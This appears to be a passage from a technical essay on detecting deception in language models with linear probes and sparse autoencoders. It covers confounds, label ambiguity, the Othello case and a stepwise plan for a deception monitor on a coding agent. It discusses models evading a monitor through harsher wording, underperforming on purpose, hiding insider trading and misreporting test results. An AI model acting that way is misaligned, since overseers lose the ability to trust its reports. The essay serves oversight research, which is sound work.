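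When selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has used the property or something else, as Barez and colleagues explain. The property may still be present. The control task is also imperfect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but always has the same label in the control task, so memorisation works unusually well there. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe was good at extracting each word's identity from the activations, and it scored 74.5 percent on random labels. That score made it look like the least selective probe, although another test suggested the opposite.

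Overseers usually have far fewer labelled examples than linguists do. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on 231 role-play responses, using activations with 4,096 coordinates. With so many more coordinates than examples, some linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of the 231 responses, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe has found deception, and researchers need to compare probes trained on real labels with probes trained on random labels, using new examples.

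### Labels that come with something else

Comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels can't reveal a confound, which is another property that varies with the label. For example, in the harmful-intent data before cleaning, a probe that detected question marks would have done much better on the real labels than on random ones.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers commonly apply difference in means to prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then measure how well the resulting direction separates other examples of the two kinds. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Every prompt contained the same task.

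The conclusion depended on the choice of wording. Across four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger models appeared more aware of being tested under 21 pairs and less aware under 15. The correlation between model size and measured awareness ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, a range that includes the results of two published studies that had disagreed about this trend. The average cosine between two directions was 0.37 when they were built from different wordings, compared with 0.9995 when they were built from the same wording and different tasks.

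Adding test examples would hardly make the score more reliable. Noël measured how reliably the score ranks models and got 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a single wording. Unlimited examples would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates are rough because they come from only four small models, but the difference is large.

The examples used for scoring were also confounded by format. Those labelled as tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use were real user requests, so format alone could separate most of them. A direction that Noël built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

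### Is it deception?

With deception, people may not agree on the correct label even after reading the whole transcript. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are mainly concerned with strategic deception, where a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Calling a response deceptive in this sense is a claim about the model's beliefs and aims. The table gives other explanations for false or misleading statements, with tests that could help tell them apart:

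| Explanation | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model gives an answer that was correct before its training data ended | Ask the same question in other contexts |
| Trained reflex | After fine-tuning, the model gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice | Change what Alice already knows |
| Role-play | As a secret agent, the model assures the president that stolen files are safe | Tell it to stop role-playing |
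| Following instructions | The model must answer a dangerous question with one letter, and picks a wrong one | Let it explain or refuse |
| Changed belief | A prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model, and it agrees | Challenge it with evidence |

The secret-agent scenario is from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it very often named AI safety researchers. It almost always dropped the character when told to stop. These questions may have made the model suspicious, but it wrote the stage directions before anyone asked them.

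In the Qwen example, by contrast, Gemini usually kept insisting that it was Qwen, except when the prompt said only to pretend. Smith and colleagues think the original prompt may have changed what the model believed, which would make its answer honest. In the one-letter example, Gemma 3 27B often added that it had picked a wrong answer on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would probably not admit this.

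Trained reflexes are harder to rule out. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Finding out would require varying the monitor or the reader and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

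Wrong labels can make a bad detector look good. Suppose 60 percent of the examples labelled deceptive are role-play, and none of the honest ones are. A probe that detects only role-play will rank those 60 percent above every honest example and do no better than guessing on the rest. Its AUROC will be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though it can't detect real deception.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using only cases where the model's written reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that this works for current models. But it leaves out deception that the model doesn't write about, so a probe could learn to recognise the stated intention and fail when the model deceives without stating one.

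### From role-play to other settings

The role-play probe that Yoo and Skapars trained did much worse on false reports about insider trading than a probe trained on those reports. They also tested it in two other settings. In one, the model has hidden its use of inside information and must answer a direct question about it. In the other, the prompt tells the model to do badly on some tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the original probe and of two attempts to improve it, along with a probe trained on each test setting:

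| Test setting | Original probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels | Trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Answer to a direct question | 0.874 | – | – | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

To improve the probe, Yoo and Skapars retrained it on a few of the 100 principal components of the role-play activations. When they used labelled examples from the test setting to choose 8 to 15 of these components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained in that setting. So the role-play data contained useful directions that the original probe hadn't relied on.

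The components with the most weight in a role-play probe mostly reflected how people talk in those scenarios. One, for example, separated answers containing an explicit "No" from admissions. A language model rated how likely each component was to be useful elsewhere, based on that component's strongest examples. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components closed 78 percent of the gap for the trading reports, but only 25 percent for deliberate underperformance. An overseer could do the same, since the method used no labels from the test settings. The evidence comes from one model, and nobody intervened on the components to check that their descriptions are accurate.

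The probe's weakest result came from a model that underperforms because the prompt tells it to. Going by Smith and colleagues' argument, this model may be following instructions rather than deceiving anyone, so a good deception probe might be right to score it low. Smith and colleagues also point out that the trading scenarios are a kind of role-play. The probe's better results there may partly reflect what the settings share apart from deception.

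### The wrong name for an Othello disc

Sometimes the labels are accurate but the network uses a different variable. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The model saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

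Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares, while small neural network probes were wrong on fewer than 2 percent. This seemed to show that the model represented the board in a way that no linear probe could decode.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed the labels instead of the probe, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for these labels were more than 99 percent accurate in the later layers. This makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because with these labels the rule for a legal move is the same for each player.

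We can see why the first hypothesis failed by writing the labels as numbers. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × p

A direction that tracks m matches the colour on Black's turns and gives the opposite colour on White's. A linear probe can add m and p but can't multiply them, while a small network can. The linear probe could still separate empty squares from occupied ones, which helps explain why it wasn't wrong more often.

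Colour was a reasonable guess, and more accurate labels would not have helped. An overseer could make a similar mistake by looking for "the statement is false" in a model that represents "the statement contradicts what the user believes". The two might match in one kind of conversation but not in another.

An SAE needs no such guess, so Othello is a good test of whether open search would have found the right variable. In a 2024 report, Robert Huben found that individual SAE latents were good detectors of only 9 out of 180 board features. Later that year, Adam Karvonen and colleagues got much better results with a range of SAE designs. Their best dictionaries could reconstruct most of the Othello board from combinations of highly precise latents, scoring about 0.95 compared with 0.99 for linear probes. But when they used only the best latent for each board feature, the average score was about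 0.52, again compared with 0.99 for the probes.

So the dictionaries represented most of the board, but often without a single latent for each combination of square and owner. The researchers could measure this because they knew the true position after every move, but nobody has a comparable record of a language model's intentions.

### Checks before trusting a named variable

An overseer with a deception probe can start by repeating the whole search, including any choice of layer or settings, with randomly assigned labels. If the probe trained on the real labels does better on new examples than all of 99 probes trained on random labels, its success is unlikely to be luck. For directions built from contrasting prompts, the comparison should also include directions with no relevant content, as in Noël's study. These controls show how well a method can appear to work when there is no real signal,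 but they will not rule out a confounded label.

Held-out settings are a better test for confounds. The overseer should choose them before training and vary more than the topic, for example by including conversations that aren't role-play and deceptions that don't involve a denial. If the overseer changes the probe because of the results, the next test needs a new setting, just as an adjusted factor model needs new data.

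Testing rival hypotheses requires examples where they predict different things. A probe that seems to detect deception might instead be detecting falsehood, role-play, instruction-following or simply the answer "No". The overseer could train a probe for each hypothesis and compare them on the misleading truths and requested fiction from the earlier checklist. In Othello, using positions from both players' turns made it possible to tell whether the model tracked pieces as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. On Black's turns alone, the black pieces always belong to the current player, so the two hypotheses would have been impossible to tell apart.

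Intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe detects. When researchers changed an Othello model's activations to represent a disc as having switched sides, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This worked for Li and colleagues even though they had described discs by colour rather than owner, because on any single turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. An overseer who intervenes on "deception" and sees more honest answers could likewise have changed a related variable, and would need to repeat the intervention in cases where the two variables don't change together.

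## When must the search start from a hypothesis?

An overseer who names a variable in advance must rule out everything else that might explain a good result. Training a dictionary first and naming the variables later would be easier, but whether this can work depends largely on the variable. Training adds a latent if it lowers the loss, and a variable that matters a lot to an overseer may hardly affect the loss.

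### How much a rare feature lowers the loss

Suppose a feature is present on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, along a direction of length one. Suppose too that it is isolated, so that no other active direction overlaps with it. An SAE without a latent for this feature has an error of a² on every token where the feature is present. If it has a latent with strength z, and λ is the weight of the L1 penalty, the loss on each of those tokens is

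(a − z)² + λz

This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, as long as a is greater than λ/2. The loss is then λa − λ²/4, so the latent has reduced it by

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

Averaged over all tokens, the expected gain is p(a − λ/2)².

With a = 4 and λ = 2, the latent has a strength of 3, and the loss on each token where the feature is present falls from 16 to 7, a gain of 9. The average gain over all tokens is 0.009 if the feature is present on one token in a thousand, and 0.000009 if it is present on one in a million. For the rarer feature to produce the same average gain as the more common one, a would have to be about 96.

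Features compete for a limited number of latents. With the same penalty, an isolated direction that appears on one token in a thousand, with a strength of only 1.5, gives a gain of 0.00025. This is about 28 times the gain from the one-in-a-million feature, yet the direction might be a minor variation in how the model represents a common word. So we should expect a dictionary to add a lot of detail about common features before it adds a latent for a rare kind of deception.

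A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, but if all k latents are already in use, a new one has to displace one of them. If the displaced latent has strength b and its direction doesn't overlap with the others, the gain is p(a² − b²), which is still proportional to frequency.

A wider dictionary helps. Song and colleagues found that whether an SAE reproducibly learns a group of related features depends on how many latents it devotes to the group relative to the number of dimensions the group occupies. Researchers can also change the training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain. If text from that domain raises a feature's frequency from one token in a million to one in a thousand, the gain from learning it rises a thousandfold. But choosing the domain already requires a hypothesis about which one matters. Changing the text may not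 be enough either, since adding labelled prompts to an SAE's training data made no significant difference for harmful intent.

### Merged, scattered and relational variables

A variable can be common and still not get its own latent, because the L1 penalty favours merging features that always occur together. If two such features are at right angles and each has strength 4, then with λ = 2, two separate latents leave a loss of 7 + 7 = 14. A single latent along their sum represents a strength of 4√2 ≈ 5.7 and leaves a loss of about 10.3. Researchers must suspect that there are two features before they can look for examples that separate them.

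Other variables are scattered over many weak directions. Suppose 100 independent cues each appear in 6 percent of deceptive texts and 2 percent of honest ones, always with a strength of 0.8. Because 0.8 is below λ/2, no cue gets a latent, however common it is. Neither does the direction of their sum, because its strength on an average deceptive text is about 0.5. A single cue has an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on labelled examples can add up all 100 cues and reach an AUROC of about 0.93.

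The hardest variables to find are those defined by a relation. In Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's definition, strategic deception relates what a model believes, what it tries to make someone else believe and what it hopes to achieve. A dictionary might have excellent latents for "the tests failed" and "the report claims success" but none for the mismatch between them. A linear probe may not find the mismatch either. Suppose it gives one point for failed tests and one for a report of success:

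| Tests | Report | Honest? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Success | No | 2 |
| Passed | Success | Yes | 1 |
| Failed | Failure | Yes | 1 |
| Passed | Failure | No | 0 |

This probe works perfectly on the first three rows but gives its lowest score to a model that hides a success, for instance to seem less capable than it is. No weighted sum of the two properties can separate the two kinds of dishonest report from the two kinds of honest report. Unless the model computes the mismatch between the properties, an overseer has to read each one separately and compare them, which requires knowing the variable's structure as well as its name.

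### Common causes and composites

Psychologists and social scientists distinguish two ways a variable can relate to its measurements. In one, called a reflective model, the variable causes the measurements. For example, Edwards (2011) describes a model in which a worker's perceived autonomy influences the answers to three questions about it. If perceived autonomy rises, all three answers should tend to rise. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) point out that factor analysis assumes a reflective model.

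In a formative model, the measurements make up the variable. The usual example is socioeconomic status. *Formative and Reflective Models* takes education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood as its four indicators. Someone who finishes a degree gains status even if the other three stay the same. With x for the indicators, the two models are

reflective: x = Λf + ε

formative: c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

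Some formative models add a term to the second equation for causes that the researcher hasn't measured. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) reserves the name "composite" for an exact weighted sum.

Factor analysis is used to find variables that explain correlations, but the parts of a composite don't have to correlate. If the four indicators of status were uncorrelated, factor analysis would find no common factor, although everyone would still have a well-defined status. Education and income do correlate, so an analysis may return a factor. But its loadings depend on how strongly each indicator correlates with the others, while the weights in a composite depend on what researchers mean by status. An indicator unrelated to the other three could have a quarter of the weight in the composite and a loading of zero on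 the factor.

Dropping that indicator because of its low loading would be a mistake. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox warned that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct" (quoted in Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008). They also argued that a formative variable can't be interpreted without external criteria, such as outcomes it should predict.

*Reconsidering Formative Measurement* argues against accepting formative models as an equal alternative, partly because of interpretational confounding, in which a variable's meaning shifts with the outcomes used to estimate its weights. A deception probe has a similar problem when its weights change with the training scenario. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, think the two-way split is too simple and distinguish between causes that share a concept, arbitrary components, and background variables.

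An SAE doesn't depend on correlations in quite the same way, but it has a similar limitation. If the parts of a composite occur separately and point in different directions, the loss favours a latent for each part but does not reward one for the particular combination people care about.

### Is deception a common cause or a composite?

If deception is a common cause, some internal state is active whenever a model deceives and affects what it says. Smith and colleagues describe a single "deception" feature of this kind as the easiest case for a detector. They compare it to interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be stressed when they lie. Current models also have something in common when they deceive strategically, because they struggle to deceive in complex ways without writing out their intent.

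The opposite view is that "deceptive" is a category observers apply to behaviour with many different causes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, moving one piece to open a line for another. Opponents can notice this habit and prepare for it, but each attack may come from a fresh search through possible moves, so the program needs no internal variable for discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception, such as trained reflexes, to have separate mechanisms by default.

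The evidence on whether different kinds of lie share a cause is mixed so far. The role-play probes worked to some extent on reports about insider trading, which suggests some shared cause, though that cause may be only role-play. But the probes on Gemma 2 27B failed on new kinds of lie, so it is unlikely that one easily found direction covers everything people call lying. A common cause is more plausible for strategic deception alone, where the model has to track what its reader believes.

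The definition of deception also requires several conditions to hold together, unlike socioeconomic status, which is a weighted sum. A high income can compensate for a lack of education, but a strong wish to mislead doesn't make a true and complete report deceptive. Even a good composite of separate latents would therefore need a rule for combining them.

Goals seem more like common causes, because a goal is supposed to explain many different actions. The cheese-seeking network had internal channels that worked like this. But Smith and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, count a system as having a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary. If the same is true of goals, a model could have a goal without any single variable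 for it. Goals are also harder to infer for a language model than for an animal. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from its actions, but we may be unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals.

Kruasom warns that good statistical fit can't establish the direction of causation, since different models can predict similar correlations. Network researchers can test the direction by intervening. If a common state produces false reports, misleading omissions and hidden successes, changing that state should affect all three. If each behavior has its own mechanism, changing one mechanism should not affect the other two behaviors.

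### When exploration has to come first

A hypothesis doesn't help an overseer who can't name the right variable. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for this case, for example to find out which concepts a model represents while it does addition.

The best starting point depends on what the overseer already has:

| Available | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named variable and labelled examples | A hypothesis | Labels let a probe use rare, weak or scattered cues |
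| A named variable but no examples | A hypothesis, tested by creating contrasts | A latent's label can't show what it misses |
| An unexplained behaviour | Exploration | The behaviour helps to rank the latents |
| Versions from before and after training | Exploration | The comparison shortens the list of latents |
| Labelled data with possible hidden cues | Exploration | Nobody can list every accidental cue in advance |
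| One model and nothing suspicious | Exploration, with low expectations | Nothing indicates which latents matter |

Exploration works best when the unknown variable is fairly common and strong, varies separately from others, and has a meaning people can recognise from the examples. The toxic persona latent met most of these conditions after fine-tuning. A goal that affects behaviour once in a million conversations would probably meet none of them. An overseer with one model and no suspicions may have no better option than to explore, but the audits of models with planted behaviours are a reason not to be reassured if the search finds nothing.

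### Exploring on one half, confirming on the other

Psychologists often combine the two kinds of search by splitting their data. They run an exploratory analysis on half the respondents, write down which questions belong to which factors, and test that structure on the other half. This keeps them from using the same coincidence to both suggest a structure and confirm it. If 32,768 latents have nothing to do with deception and each has a 1 percent chance of passing a test by luck, about 328 will pass on the first half of the data. Only about three of those will also pass on the second half.

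A random split doesn't protect against confounds. If all the deceptive examples come from role-play, both halves will contain the same accidental cues. For a language model, it is better to put each scenario entirely in one half, which also stops tokens from the same conversation from appearing in both.

Target rotation lets a researcher use a theory without specifying everything. In the partial version, the researcher names only the loadings that should be near zero and lets the data determine the rest. A partial target is therefore less able than a full Procrustes target to force the data into a chosen pattern.

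Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM), which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2009, lets every question load on every factor, as EFA does, and the researcher can rotate the result towards a target. It also provides tests of fit and lets the researcher compare groups or relate the factors to outcomes, as in CFA. With 30 facets and five factors, ESEM estimates loadings for all 150 combinations, whereas a strict confirmatory model would allow only 30. It can therefore accommodate an anger facet that belongs partly to neuroticism and partly to agreeableness. In 2010 Herbert Marsh and colleagues applied ESEM to answers from 3,390 people to a 60-question Big Five questionnaire. It fitted better than CFA and gave factors less correlated with one another.

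Rotation doesn't change the fit, so a model with five factors fits equally well whichever target the researcher chooses. Good fit therefore supports the number of factors but not the theory about which questions belong to which factor. The researcher has to judge that theory from the loadings, preferably in new data.

### Dictionaries with some supervised latents

An SAE can combine the two kinds of search in one dictionary by reserving some latents for named concepts and leaving the rest free. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, trained such a dictionary, called G-SAE, on Llama 3 8B. It has 24,576 latents. For each reserved latent, a second term in the loss penalizes the difference between its activation, which runs from 0 to 1, and a human label:

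loss = reconstruction error − average of [y log z + (1 − y) log(1 − z)]

Here y is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. The table shows how accurately the best single latent detected them:

| Concept | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 |
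| Private information | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Average of the three | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match one reserved latent, and more than 750 for some kinds of private information, such as telephone numbers. This is good evidence that ordinary dictionaries spread concepts people care about over many latents.

The G-SAE result is weaker evidence for using a dictionary as a detector. The second term in its loss is the logistic regression loss, so a reserved latent is essentially a linear probe trained inside an SAE. The main comparison was with an ordinary SAE trained without labels, so it doesn't show that G-SAE detects concepts better than a separate probe would.

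Toxicity improved least. When Härle and colleagues removed the latent reserved for it, the next best latent was only about 7 percentage points less accurate. They suggest splitting toxicity into narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity. That would make sense if toxicity is more of a composite than a common cause, and deception might need to be split too.

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an SAE without labels and then adds supervision. The researchers tested it on GPT-2, fine-tuned on questions about 1,000 invented people. They reserved six latents, one for each kind of fact in the questions, such as a birth date or a university, and left another 10,000 free. The supervised stage rewards the right reserved latent for each question. It also penalizes correlations between reserved and free latents, so that the free ones don't carry the same information. Swapping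 which reserved latent was active switched the kind of fact the model gave in 94.8 percent of attempts.

They caution that the one-to-one match between latents and concepts comes from the supervision and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the facts. An overseer could likewise train a latent to match the label "deception" even if the model has no variable for deception.

The timing of supervision seems to matter. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025) warns that introducing labels too early can pull the whole code towards the training labels and destroy structure that would generalise. Its method therefore starts training without labels and gradually increases their weight. Härle and colleagues found that adding supervision to an existing SAE, instead of supervising from the start, made the best latent more accurate for all three groups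 of concepts (0.76 versus 0.64 for private information) but worsened reconstruction.

Named latents can also fill gaps in a dictionary. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an SAE with 65,536 latents trained on an image model. It lacked latents for 27 to 45 percent of the concepts in two lists related to its own training images. This probably overstates the gap, because each latent could count towards only one concept, so near-synonyms could not share one. The researchers removed the least useful latents and added latents for missing concepts that users had specified. Across several models, interpretability scores rose by an average of 32.1 percent and steering scores by an average of 14.5 percent.

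*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) specifies the concept structure in advance and uses no L1 penalty. Its method could combine concepts in new ways in the text representations of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. None of these supervised dictionaries was built to detect deception, where the labels themselves are in doubt. Combining named and free latents would help an overseer mainly because the free ones can reveal what else varies with the label.

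### Building a deception monitor

Suppose an overseer wants to monitor a coding agent that runs software tests and reports the results to a user. The numerical targets below are examples. An overseer should set its own according to how much harm a missed deception or a false alarm would do.

1. Define the variable. The agent deceives if it tries to make the user believe something about the tests that it takes to be false, in order to achieve something, such as getting its work approved. Two people apply this definition separately to 100 transcripts. The step fails if they disagree on more than ten. A fallback is to detect statements that the agent believes to be false, which are easier to produce and label, but this would miss reports that mislead by omission.

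2. Collect examples in which the parts of the definition vary separately. The tests should sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and the reports should include all four combinations of result and claim. The agent must write the reports itself, since a false sentence that researchers put in its mouth needn't involve any intent. To check for intent, they vary what the user knows. A dog that whines to be let out, even when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, an agent that claims success even to a user who has the test log open may be following a habit. The step fails if false reports don't depend on what the user knows, or if one of the combinations never occurs. The overseer can then build a monitor for false reports, but shouldn't call it a deception monitor.

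3. Explore half the scenarios. The overseer trains probes, reads the latents that best separate deceptive from honest reports, and lists every other difference between the two groups. The step fails if length, formatting or a stock phrase separates them nearly as well as the probes do. The data then need correcting before any further training.

4. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong. If deception is a common cause, one direction should detect both false claims of success and hidden successes. If it isn't, the monitor needs separate readings of the test result and the claim, with a rule for comparing them. The overseer writes down the choice, along with the layer, the weights and the threshold, before looking at the other half of the scenarios. The step fails if every possible result would fit the hypothesis.

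5. Confirm on the other half. The target might be to catch 80 percent of deceptive reports while flagging no more than 1 percent of honest ones. Even with no false alarms at all, it takes about 300 honest reports to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. The step fails if the monitor misses the target, or does no better than a language model that reads the log and the report. After a failure, these scenarios become part of the exploratory data, and the next attempt needs new ones.

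6. Intervene on whatever the monitor reads. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because it shows only that information is present. If the hypothesis is a common cause, weakening it should make the agent more honest about both failures and successes without making its code worse. If nothing changes, the monitor may still be useful for detection, but the overseer has no evidence that it reads a cause of deception.

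7. Test the frozen monitor in a setting that played no part in its design. This could be an agent that summarises financial records, with deceptions that people discovered by other means and that the agent didn't mention in its written reasoning. The step fails if the monitor misses the target from step 5, in which case the overseer can rely on it only for reports about software tests.

Even a monitor that passes every step would raise many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one report in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 reports, a monitor that exactly meets the target in step 5 would catch 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 999 honest ones. Someone would have to check about 13 flagged reports to find each deceptive one.
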